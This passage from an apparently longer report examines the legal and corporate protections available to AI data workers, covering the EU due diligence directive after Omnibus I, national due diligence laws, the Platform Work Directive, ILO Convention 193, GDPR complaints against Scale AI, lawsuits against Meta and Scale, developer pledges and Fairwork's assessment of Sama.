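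The European Coalition for Corporate Justice (2026), a network that campaigns for corporate accountability, argues that Omnibus I "severely weakened" the law and blames lobbying by a handful of multinationals, though it still calls the Directive a critical step forward. Other critics object to how the EU made the changes. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, cites SOMO's finding that eleven multinationals coordinated efforts to derail the law. ClientEarth notes that the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in November 2025. These complaints are serious, but they concern the process, and the changes themselves could still be good.

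For raters, the official case is strongest on questionnaires. A supplier that underpays its workers is unlikely to admit it on a form. A developer would learn more by checking its own prices and talking to raters, so little is lost if it sends fewer forms. Schönfelder and Streibelt (2025), two lawyers who advise on due diligence, likewise argue in *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* that the core duties remain strong. They consider the smaller number of covered companies the most critical loss.

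The cost argument is a much weaker justification for cutting liability, because that cut doesn't reduce anyone's paperwork. The official reason was that liability is better left to member states. Companies avoid some lawsuits but have to deal with 27 sets of national rules. For a rater at the developer that paid 45 cents, this was probably the most damaging change in the package.

### What could still change before 2029?

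Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the Directive into national law. They can't add to the core duties on finding and addressing harm, but they can be stricter about suspension, remedies, consultation and enforcement. A country could require developers to consult raters before suspending a supplier. It could also let unions sue on raters' behalf and apply its own liability rules to harm in Kenya or the Philippines. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice hopes that national lawmakers will restore what Omnibus I removed. Governments that worry about losing business to their neighbours may prefer to do the minimum.

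The European Commission's guidelines could settle some of the open questions about scoping and purchasing. The Commission extended its consultation to 14 August 2026 (*EU Commission runs consultation on CSDDD implementation guidelines*, 2026). The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) wants the guidelines to follow the UN Guiding Principles closely. The employers' group BusinessEurope agrees to some extent, asking in *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D) Guidelines* (2026) for alignment with international standards and for help where companies face conflicting laws or can't get information.

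The Commission also has to publish model contract clauses by 26 July 2027. In *European Commission Opens Consultation on CS3D Implementation Guidelines* (2026), K&L Gates expects these clauses to avoid shifting a buyer's duties unfairly onto its suppliers. A clause requiring a living income for raters would meet that aim if it also required the buyer to pay a price that covers it. The Directive sets no deadline for sector-specific guidance, so specific advice on data work may come late or not at all.

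The United States wants much larger changes. In comments on the guidelines in August, the US government said it would "take any actions necessary" against unreasonable burdens on American commerce (Wälde, 2026, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*). It also wants the EU to address US concerns about applying the Directive to companies from countries with "relevant high-quality regulations", according to Just Style, a clothing industry publication.

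Three people familiar with the trade talks expected joint statements on non-tariff barriers in the autumn, according to Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). But neither a joint statement nor the Commission's guidelines can exempt American companies, because the size thresholds and the rule covering non-EU companies are in Article 2 of the Directive. To exempt them, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Directive again.

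## Which other laws protect data workers or bind the companies that buy their work?

Data workers with complaints cannot use the EU due diligence directive until July 2029, so they have to rely on other laws until then. Ordinary labour and data protection laws have been the most useful so far. Workers and campaigners have used them against Meta in Kenya and against Scale AI in California and Europe. France, Germany and Norway also have due diligence laws in force. All three laws cover services as well as goods, but they apply to AI developers mostly through local subsidiaries and customers.

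### Due diligence laws in France, Germany and Norway

| | France: duty of vigilance (2017) | Germany: Supply Chain Act (2023) | Norway: Transparency Act (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Head office in France, and at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide | Head office or branch in Germany, and at least 1,000 employees there | Two of three: 50 employees, NOK 70 million in sales, NOK 35 million in assets. Foreign companies count if they owe tax in Norway |
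| Suppliers | Those with an "established commercial relationship" with the company | Direct suppliers, and others once the company has substantiated knowledge of possible abuse | The whole chain |
| Enforcement | Court orders and damages | A federal agency, with fines of up to 2% of turnover | The Consumer Authority, and questions from the public |
| Known use for data work | Formal notice to Teleperformance | None | None |

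The French law covers Teleperformance because of its worldwide workforce, but Mistral is too small to be covered. The law requires covered companies to publish a plan that maps the risks to people, explains how the company checks its suppliers, and gives workers a way to report problems. If a union or NGO considers the plan inadequate, it can send a formal notice, and the company has three months to comply before the case can go to court.

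UNI Global Union and Sherpa, a French legal NGO, sent Teleperformance such a notice in July 2019 about workers in countries including Colombia. Unions took that dispute to the French contact point in 2020. The September 2026 notice directly concerns annotation, and its three-month period ends in December.

A ruling against La Poste, the French postal service, gives some idea of what a judge might order. In December 2023 a Paris court found the company's risk map too vague in a case about undocumented workers at its parcel subcontractors. The court ordered a more precise map and better checks, but declined to choose specific safeguards. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025. By the same logic, a judge could order Teleperformance to list annotation in Kenya as a risk and explain how it checks conditions there, but probably wouldn't set a task rate or limit exposure to violent images.

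The phrase "established commercial relationship" could leave some raters unprotected. A company that has bought labels from the same supplier for three years clearly has one, but a company that auctions each batch separately could argue that it doesn't, even if the same few suppliers keep winning.

The German act defines a supply chain as everything needed to make a company's products or provide its services, so it covers the ratings a company buys. The agency that enforces the act has already applied it to another service, trucking. In 2023, a Polish haulier's unpaid drivers went on strike at a motorway stop near Gräfenhausen, and the agency investigated companies that had used the haulier.

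A chatbot is a harder case. If Google's German subsidiary sells access to Gemini, while the American parent develops the model and hires GlobalLogic, then the subsidiary's direct supplier is its parent and GlobalLogic is an indirect supplier. The subsidiary has to look into GlobalLogic only once it has substantiated knowledge of a possible abuse, though press coverage of the raters' dispute arguably provides that.

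The German act is also weaker on pay than the EU directive. It defines an adequate wage by the minimum wage and the law of the place of work, which gives little protection to a freelancer in Nairobi with no legal minimum. The EU directive protects a living income for self-employed people.

In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the annual report that companies must publish and limit fines to serious breaches. Companies would still have to find and address harm. The reports matter more for data work than for better-known supply chains, because outsiders have few other ways to learn which German companies buy data labels.

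Norway's law is the easiest for an outsider to use. Any person, including a rater in Manila, can write to a covered company and ask how it deals with harm connected to a particular product or service. The company normally has three weeks to answer. It can refuse a vague request and can usually withhold trade secrets, but it can't use either reason to hide actual human rights abuses it knows about.

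A rater could therefore ask a Norwegian bank about the people who rated the model behind its chatbot. If the bank has never asked the model's developer about these workers, it has no abuses to disclose, but an honest answer would reveal that its due diligence hadn't covered them. The law doesn't clearly require the bank to name its suppliers.

These laws have had little visible effect on AI companies. Johnston concluded in 2025 that AI companies were not complying with the supply chain laws that applied to them.

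### What can national lawmakers still add?

Omnibus I, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), makes it harder to build on these laws. Member states can't change its core duties on finding and addressing harm, or its rules on complaints, monitoring and public statements. They may also cut back their older due diligence laws to match, "in particular their scope".

France could use this permission to exempt some suppliers from its law. That law has no minimum turnover, while the Directive covers only companies with a turnover of more than €1.5 billion. Teleperformance has roughly 500,000 employees and a turnover of €10 billion, or about €20,000 per employee. At that rate, an outsourcing firm would need 75,000 employees to reach the Directive's threshold. A French supplier with 12,000 annotators is covered by the French law today, but would not be if France adopted the threshold.

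Norway isn't in the EU, but it adopts much EU business law through the European Economic Area, and Omnibus I is labelled "Text with EEA relevance". If Norway has to apply the Directive, companies could argue that the public's right to ask questions goes beyond the fixed rules on annual statements. Norway could answer that replying to one person differs from publishing a statement. That argument seems right, but nobody has tested it.

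Countries may still adopt more specific due diligence rules, including rules on "specific products, services or situations", under recital 38 of Omnibus I (a paragraph of its introductory text) and the article it explains. This is the best opening for new law. The recital gives emerging risks as a reason for allowing such rules.

The recital's wording is confusing because it allows national rules on "specific sectors of activity" but not rules "regulating due diligence in an entire sector". These statements are consistent only if a country may regulate a particular problem within a sector but may not write a complete due diligence code for that sector.

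On that reading, a French law requiring AI developers to carry out due diligence on everything they buy would probably fail. A law requiring anyone who sells a chatbot in France to make sure raters are paid for waiting time and qualification tests would have a much better chance. It could also require limits on raters' exposure to violent material. Either law could cover Mistral, because the size thresholds are not among the fixed provisions.

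A developer would probably argue that this is really a general duty, and the Court of Justice would have to decide how specific a rule must be. A narrower rule is safer legally but easier for a developer to avoid by changing the task. For example, a law about "choosing between two chatbot answers" wouldn't cover rubric writing.

A country could instead pass an ordinary labour law. The amended Directive does not affect national law on employment and social rights, except for general due diligence duties. But labour law normally protects people who work in the country that passed it, and a French developer can buy ratings from workers anywhere.

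### Does the Platform Work Directive stop at the EU's borders?

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers "platform work performed in the Union", wherever the platform has its headquarters. Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* includes remote micro-tasks and online freelancing in that work. The law therefore covers a freelancer who rates answers for Outlier in Vienna, although Outlier's owner, Scale AI, is in San Francisco. It doesn't cover a freelancer who does the same task in Nairobi, even if a French company develops the model.

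For workers in the EU, the law makes it easier to claim employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. A rater who gains employee status could then claim the national minimum wage, at least in countries that have one.

The directive's rules on automated management also cover genuine freelancers. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems, provide human review of significant decisions and give workers a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Alejandra, the Peruvian whose Appen account closed overnight, got an automated list of possible reasons. If she had done the same work in a country that applied the directive, the platform would have had to give her written reasons,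 and a human would have had to make the decision.

This protection may also give platforms a reason to recruit elsewhere. Unlike a delivery company, a data-work platform can often replace a worker in Milan with one in Manila, unless the task requires Italian or local knowledge. The directive therefore probably protects people who rate answers in European languages better than people who label street scenes.

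Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about half of the countries without a law were debating one.

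The delay matters because an EU directive doesn't by itself bind a private company. Until Austria passes a law to implement the directive, the rater in Vienna can't enforce it directly against Scale AI, though Austrian courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

### The ILO's treaty on platform work

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. It covers online work such as data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), and applies to the self-employed as well as employees. In principle it suits data work much better than the EU's platform law, because a country can ratify it wherever the platform's customers are.

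The treaty protects freelancers' pay less than its scope suggests. Governments must ensure that platforms pay workers on time and explain any deductions, but they must guarantee the minimum wage only for employees and need only consider extending it to others. In the invented contract where freelancers earned $2.40 an hour, the treaty would entitle them to an explanation of any deductions, but not to the $4 an hour they need.

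It does more for health. Governments must take measures to prevent work-related illness among all platform workers, and must let them leave a situation that presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, gives the example of an online worker who stops looking at harmful content. A platform could answer that trauma usually builds up over months, so no single image is an imminent danger. The general duty to prevent illness seems a firmer basis for exposure limits and counselling. (De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, which may explain some of his more generous readings.)

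The treaty's greatest limitation for data work is its definition of an intermediary, which includes firms in the subcontracting chain between a platform and a worker. If Remotasks used a local recruiter in Nairobi, the recruiter would count, but OpenAI would not, because it is the platform's customer. The treaty can therefore make a government regulate the firms that organise raters' work, but it doesn't require it to regulate the developer that sets the price.

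Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the treaty also binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States, home to most of the large suppliers, voted against it, the United Kingdom abstained, and Indonesia voted in favour. Delegates ran out of time to finish a planned recommendation with more detailed guidance, so governments that ratify the treaty will have to work out for themselves how the rules apply to a job made up of six-minute tasks.

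### The data protection complaints against Outlier

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, already protects freelancers as fully as employees. Five complaints against Scale AI will test how useful it is to data workers. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed them on 27 October 2026, each on behalf of one worker. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Scale AI subjects people on Outlier to invasive tracking and biometric checks.

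Workers filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, two with the Austrian regulator and one each with the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. When a company has a main establishment in the EU, one national regulator normally takes the lead. Scale AI has none, so each worker complained in their home country, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

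The complaints make three main allegations:

- Outlier runs trackers from companies such as LinkedIn, Facebook and TikTok while people work. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input.
- Workers have to go through repeated identity checks by a company called Persona, with identity documents and video of their faces.
- Four workers asked for copies of their personal data and got no answer.

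Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

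Preventing fraud is a more convincing defence of identity checks than of advertising trackers. A platform has good reason to check who is working, though perhaps not so often. Telling LinkedIn or Facebook which page a rater has open seems much less likely to prevent fraud.

Consent is a weak justification in either case if someone has to agree to earn money, since the GDPR requires people to give consent freely. Scale AI seems to recognise this problem with a separate Outlier tool, which captures workers' screens about once a minute on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the tool's notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests" and expressly not on consent. Workers may refuse the tool, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

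The unanswered requests may matter most for pay. A platform's logs can record how long a rater waited, which tests she took and which tasks the client rejected. With a copy, she could calculate her effective wage and use the records in a wage claim. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply.

Raters outside Europe can also use the GDPR if the company handling their data is established in the EU. Clickworker is a German company, so the Colombian worker who worried about what it would do with submitted photos and videos could ask it for an explanation under European law. An Outlier worker in Colombia probably couldn't, because Scale AI has no establishment in the EU and wouldn't be monitoring anyone in Europe.

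### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and its supplier Sama in Nairobi in 2022, alleging exploitation and union-busting. A group of 43 moderators began a blacklisting case in 2023, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it is a foreign company and did not employ the moderators.

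In an interim ruling in June 2023, a judge treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer because they did Meta's work on its systems and to its standards. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases against the company could go ahead, but it did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

The reasoning could also apply to annotation. A developer that supplies the software, writes the rater instructions and sets the accuracy target might count as the raters' employer, even if their contracts name another company. This would go further than the UN Guiding Principles, under which a developer can share responsibility for harm without becoming anyone's employer. The argument would be weaker where an outsourcing firm runs its own software and decides how to organise the work.

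A win would not necessarily make the next case easier, because Kenya's parliament can change the law. A 2024 Senate bill proposed making outsourcing firms, not their clients, liable for claims by the firms' workers. Supporters of such a rule want to attract foreign clients and the jobs they bring. But the rule would leave a moderator with a claim only against the company that has less money and less control over the work. In July 2023, Kenyan labellers who worked on ChatGPT asked parliament to investigate their working conditions.

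### Wage and injury suits in the United States

In December 2024 and January 2025, former workers filed two lawsuits in California accusing Scale AI of wrongly treating them as contractors and underpaying them. Other workers sued the company in January 2025 over psychological injury from disturbing tasks. In May 2025, Surge AI, a supplier that recruits through the DataAnnotation platform, faced a suit over contractor status and unpaid training.

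California law presumes that a worker is an employee, not a contractor, unless the company proves that she is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. Suppliers would find the second condition especially hard to meet, since they sell the labels and ratings these workers produce. They might meet the third more easily for lawyers and doctors, who have established professions outside the platform.

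The Missouri freelancer in the earlier example received $385.70 for 33 hours at the computer. If she had been an employee and all those hours had counted as work, the minimum wage of $13.75 an hour would have entitled her to $453.75. That is $68.05 more a week, or about $3,400 over 50 weeks. Few lawyers would take a case that small on its own, so workers depend on class actions, and a contract that requires private arbitration can prevent them from bringing one.

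Government enforcement could avoid that obstacle, but the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI's pay practices in May 2025, without settling whether the workers were employees. Many such cases end in a settlement, which would also leave that question open.

Workers can still get money from the client through a settlement. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who had sued over psychological harm, although they worked for its contractors. Roughly 11,000 people were eligible, so the average was under $5,000 each before legal fees. That is little for lasting trauma, but more than any rater has obtained through the UN Guiding Principles. The settlement did not cover the Kenyan moderators who did similar work for Meta, and American wage law generally wouldn't help them either, because it covers work done in the United States.

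### Why do laws about goods miss data work?

California also has a supply chain law, but it covers only retailers and manufacturers with more than $100 million in worldwide sales. They have to publish what they do about slavery and trafficking in the supply chains of the "tangible goods" they sell. So a retailer such as Amazon wouldn't have to mention the people who label images on Mechanical Turk, and a company that sells only access to a chatbot doesn't have to publish anything.

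Import bans on goods made with forced labour also leave a gap for data work. American customs officers can stop physical goods at a port, but preference data arrives over the internet. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that "articles" in another part of the tariff law containing the American ban means physical things, which excludes files sent electronically. The EU's ban, which applies from December 2027, also covers products.

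It is less clear whether a physical product that contains a trained model counts as made with forced labour. If annotators were forced to outline pedestrians and a carmaker used their labels to train its driving software, a regulator could argue that forced labour went into the car. The argument has some merit, but the regulator would first have to prove forced labour, and most complaints about data work concern low pay, insecurity or distress.

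Adding "and services" to such laws would close part of the gap, but lawmakers would also need to require more than disclosure. Under the UK's Modern Slavery Act, which covers companies that supply services, a company can comply by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps against slavery in its supply chain.

### Does the EU AI Act cover the people who label data?

The AI Act regulates labels more than the working conditions of the people who make them. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage annotation and labelling well enough for the system's purpose, and must document their labelling procedures. An inspector could ask how many people checked each label and what instructions they had, but the Act doesn't require records of the workers' pay, deadlines or counselling.

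Crowdwork platforms may also have duties under the Act because it classes AI systems as high-risk if an employer or platform uses them to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour. A platform that uses such a system on raters in the EU would have to provide human oversight, as it would for workers in any other occupation.

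## What do AI companies and their suppliers do now, and does it help workers?

Several AI developers now promise decent pay or safe conditions for data workers, but outsiders can seldom check these promises because developers rarely disclose who their suppliers are or what they pay them. At Sama, a supplier with most of its staff in Nairobi, an outside assessment led to improvements, though mostly small ones. The improvements did little for the 1,108 employees Sama moved to lay off in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract.

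### What do the developers promise?

The main voluntary standard for buyers comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016. In its sourcing guidelines, the group asks developers to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot before the full project, choose workers who suit the task, check that the instructions are clear, and keep a channel open for workers' questions. The pilot may be the most practical of these, because a developer that had timed a few raters would know whether three minutes is enough for a comparison.

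DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the best-documented adopter. It tested the guidelines with its research teams and described the experience in a 2022 joint case study with the Partnership. Google stated in its December 2023 technical report on Gemini that all its data enrichment workers earned at least a local living wage.

That is hard to reconcile with what some of Google's American raters earned. According to Silva, the Appen workers who helped train the model now called Gemini were making up to $14.50 an hour after their 2023 pay rise. A living wage for a single adult in Missouri is roughly $20 an hour. Google may use a lower benchmark, or it may have meant only the data its own researchers commissioned. Nobody outside the company can tell without a list of suppliers and pay rates.

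Anthropic also discusses these workers in its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. It said that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices, and that its contracts include standards for crowd workers' wellbeing. It did not give a minimum pay rate.

Microsoft has assessed the human rights risks in its AI supply chain and found low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions among the risks to data workers. This is a good first step in due diligence. Microsoft is unusually well placed to take the next step because it hosts a crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects to suppliers such as Appen and Clickworker. It could probably measure unpaid waiting time on the platform without a survey.

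Meta and Amazon rely on more general rules for their suppliers. Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their local market and provide on-site support from trained practitioners, according to the Associated Press (2026). The support rule is useful, but the pay rule is weak because a supplier can exceed a low industry standard and still pay too little to live on.

TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay its contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, and that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the price also had to cover its infrastructure, supervisors and quality checkers. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

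On these figures, OpenAI resembles the developer that paid 80 cents per comparison in the invented contract. It apparently paid Sama enough to allow better wages, so it would be difficult to argue that the price forced Sama to pay so little. But OpenAI was still responsible for finding out what the labellers earned and pressing for higher wages.

Such figures usually become public only through leaks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, rated ten developers in 2023 on their openness about seven aspects of data labour, including wages, locations and protections. On average, they earned 17% of the available points. Their openness has not improved much since. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed many of the questions.

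Suppliers promise less on pay than Google does. Appen told SOMO that its new rates guarantee at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said that its safeguards have the same effect. These guarantees protect workers less if the companies don't count time spent waiting or taking unpaid tests as work. Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 suppliers on SOMO's list, and all four scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage.

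### What did Fairwork's ratings change at Sama?

Fairwork (2025) rates suppliers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each of these five principles is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. On pay, for example, the first point requires the minimum wage for every hour worked, and the second requires a living wage. Researchers read the company's documents, question its managers and interview workers. They then show the company a provisional score, so it can send more evidence or change its policies. Fairwork has used the same principles to assess Appen and Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise.

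Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African centres in 2023 and initially scored zero. It then made 24 changes and commitments, which raised its score to five. On reassessment, Fairwork identified seven of those commitments that it could not confirm Sama had carried out. The final score, in October 2025, was three.

Fairwork had given credit for promises in 2023, but in 2025 it set out to reward only policies and practices already in place, so this drop doesn't mean that Sama had become a worse employer. Some conditions had improved. Sama had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software, and its contracts now lasted as long as the worker's assigned project.

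Sama made or promised another 22 changes during the second assessment. It agreed to count compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and delays outside workers' control as paid time. It also stopped assigning night shifts to mothers for at least five months after maternity leave. These changes help the workers affected. The pay rise was a much smaller gain. The lowest monthly salary in Kenya rose 2.3%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238). Sama says it pays a living wage, but its calculation leaves out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants.

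Sama still had no permanent contracts, even for people who had worked there for years, and it left some workers "benched" without pay while they waited for a new contract. Many workers were afraid that they would not get another contract if they complained. One worker told Fairwork that freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice". The company had adopted a policy on freedom of association but had not recognised any independent workers' body.

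Fairwork's rating of Sama rests on limited evidence. Sama didn't give Fairwork access to its sites or approve a survey of all its staff, so the researchers recruited 32 workers, about 1% of Sama's East African workforce, through their own contacts, unions and social media. People with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked proof that Sama met the standard.

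The scoring can also be generous. Sama got the minimum wage point after it rewrote its overtime policy, although some workers had said they were pressured to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. It was too early to know whether the new policy would stop this.

The biggest gap in protection for Sama's workers was that the client could cancel the project. A contract that lasts as long as the project gives a worker some security, but only until the client cancels. Fairwork now offers developers a certification scheme that encourages them to put its standards into their contracts with suppliers. To close this gap, the scheme would need to cover how those contracts end.

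### Meta's glasses and the end of the Sama contract

Sama's workers in Nairobi labelled images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's models to interpret what the camera records. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into this work, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The reporters had spoken to more than 30 Sama employees (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

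The workers said they had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and had seen bank card details. The footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but one worker doubted that these users understood what they were sharing, saying "If they knew they wouldn't be recording" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that workers had no way to flag footage they thought was filmed without consent, and could not refuse it without risking their jobs. Britain's data protection regulator asked Meta for information, its Kenyan counterpart announced an investigation, and an American law firm sued on behalf of consumers. These responses all concerned the privacy of the people in the footage, and none addressed the workers' conditions.

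On 16 April, less than seven weeks after the investigation appeared, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 employees because Meta had ended a major contract. Most of them worked on the cancelled programme, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). They made up about a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce.

Meta said it was leaving because Sama did not meet its standards, Africanews (2026) reported, but declined to specify which ones. Sama said it was surprised and that Meta had never told it of any failure. *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (Kimani, 2026) reports that Sama had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. Sama maintained that its staff had living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling.

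Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing workers for speaking out and that its standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to this allegation. The timing makes the allegation plausible but doesn't prove it. Meta might have decided that it could no longer trust Sama with private footage, and a company can have good reason to drop a supplier that leaks its customers' data. However, describing a practice to a journalist without identifying anyone is much easier to defend than leaking the footage.

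Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* on 9 November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama cited lawsuits, which may well have been expensive, but it had also lost a major Meta contract that year, and it is hard to separate the two causes from outside.

The liquidation also makes Meta a more important defendant in the Kenyan cases, because former moderators are seeking $1.6 billion and a company in liquidation is unlikely to be able to pay much of that. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation in Kenya, is calling for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing.

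### Did Meta consider the harm of leaving?

If Meta left because of how Sama treated its staff, it should first have weighed the harm that leaving would do to workers, as the UN Guiding Principles recommend. It should also have told Sama what was wrong and pressed for changes, but Sama says it heard nothing. If Meta left for commercial or security reasons, this part of the Principles fits less well. But leaving was still Meta's decision, and under Principle 13 companies should avoid contributing to harm through their own activities.

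A randomised study by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar gives unusually good evidence of how much a job at Sama helped workers. It followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course, and Vota (2026) summarises it in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Those who got the training and a referral to a Sama job later earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, and women earned 60% more. Those who got only the training were no better off after two and a half years.

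So the gain seems to have come from access to the job, and someone who loses the job may lose much of that gain. People in the study who had left Sama still reported higher earnings, which suggests the experience had some value elsewhere. But they weren't a random group, and they had left one at a time, whereas in April more than a thousand people with similar skills were about to start looking for work in the same city.

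(The study put pay at Sama's delivery centre at about $301 a month, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Sama has claimed to pay four times the local minimum.)

Meta could have made its departure less harmful at little cost. The Next Web reports that the workers had six days' notice. Kenyan law gives redundant employees a month's notice or a month's pay in its place, plus severance pay, so six days' notice alone can't have met Sama's obligations. At the lowest salary in Kenya, 1,108 workers earn about $264,000 a month in total, so if Meta had kept the work going for another three months, wages would have come to about $800,000, plus Sama's other costs.

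Meta could also have asked its next supplier to consider hiring the same workers. In an earlier change of supplier, Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 and Majorel took over the work for Facebook. The former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel never got an interview, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Their lawyers allege that Majorel had told its recruiters to avoid them.

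This doesn't mean that Meta had to keep buying from Sama indefinitely. But in their public accounts, neither company mentions any assessment by Meta of what would happen to the workers. Whatever its reason for leaving, Meta fell short of the UN standard unless it made such an assessment privately and acted on it.

### Will buyers move to quieter suppliers?

Sama invited outside researchers in and adopted a policy on unions before it lost its contract and then closed. The manager of a rival supplier could conclude that if scrutiny makes a supplier more expensive or embarrassing, buyers can switch to one that attracts less of it. On this view, due diligence mostly harms the workers whose conditions are already the most visible.

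Some of the evidence from data work fits this view. Google ended its contract with Appen about a year after the raters won their pay rise. It told the Guardian that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. That doesn't show that the pay rise was the reason, but other workers might reasonably suspect it. Suppliers fear losing clients too. When Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he led an attempt to unionise, its letter said that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. (Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.)

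The most worrying precedent comes from mining. A 2010 US law required listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. This made it easier for companies to leave than to stay and improve conditions, and many buyers began avoiding the region. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) estimated that infant mortality more than doubled in villages near the affected mines.

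Campaigns over wages at shoe and clothing factories in Indonesia had more encouraging results. In the 1990s, campaigners pressed Nike, Adidas and Reebok to address pay at their suppliers there. Harrison and Scorse (2010) found that the campaigns led to large real wage increases at the targeted factories. Profits fell and some smaller plants became more likely to close, but the researchers found no significant loss of employment overall.

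Data work may be less secure than shoemaking because a developer can send tasks to another country without moving machines or waiting for a shipment. Raters' language skills and training give them some protection, but workers who outline pedestrians in images have less. The Indonesian result therefore can't be used to predict what would happen in Nairobi.

Keeping quiet doesn't protect workers much either, because they can lose their work for reasons unrelated to complaints. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, Google moved to cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep its plans from a competitor. Within days, OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). A month later, Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 contractors.

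The clothing industry has dealt with this problem more directly. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 brands eventually signed a legally binding safety agreement, the Accord. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs, and they promised to keep up their orders from Bangladesh for the first two years. AI developers could similarly commit to a minimum rate and a guaranteed volume of work. A supplier could then raise pay without worrying that its clients would leave the following month.

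### Do audits produce anything besides paperwork?

Audits in the clothing industry have failed badly at times. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after it was certified for good working conditions. Auditors had also visited factories in Rana Plaza but did not check whether the building was safe. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) studied Nike's audits of hundreds of suppliers and found that monitoring alone had limited results.

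Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them. This is a reason to be cautious about the Directive's rule on independent audits, which makes the developer pay only when the business partner is small or medium-sized.

A supplier's own figures can be even less reliable. A case study reported that 85% of Sama's former workers had stayed in work or education, but Vota points out that the survey behind this figure had a poor response rate. When an outside group reviewed the company's evidence in 2016, only 32% of the former workers in the sample had completed the follow-up survey. People with good jobs may have been more willing to answer.

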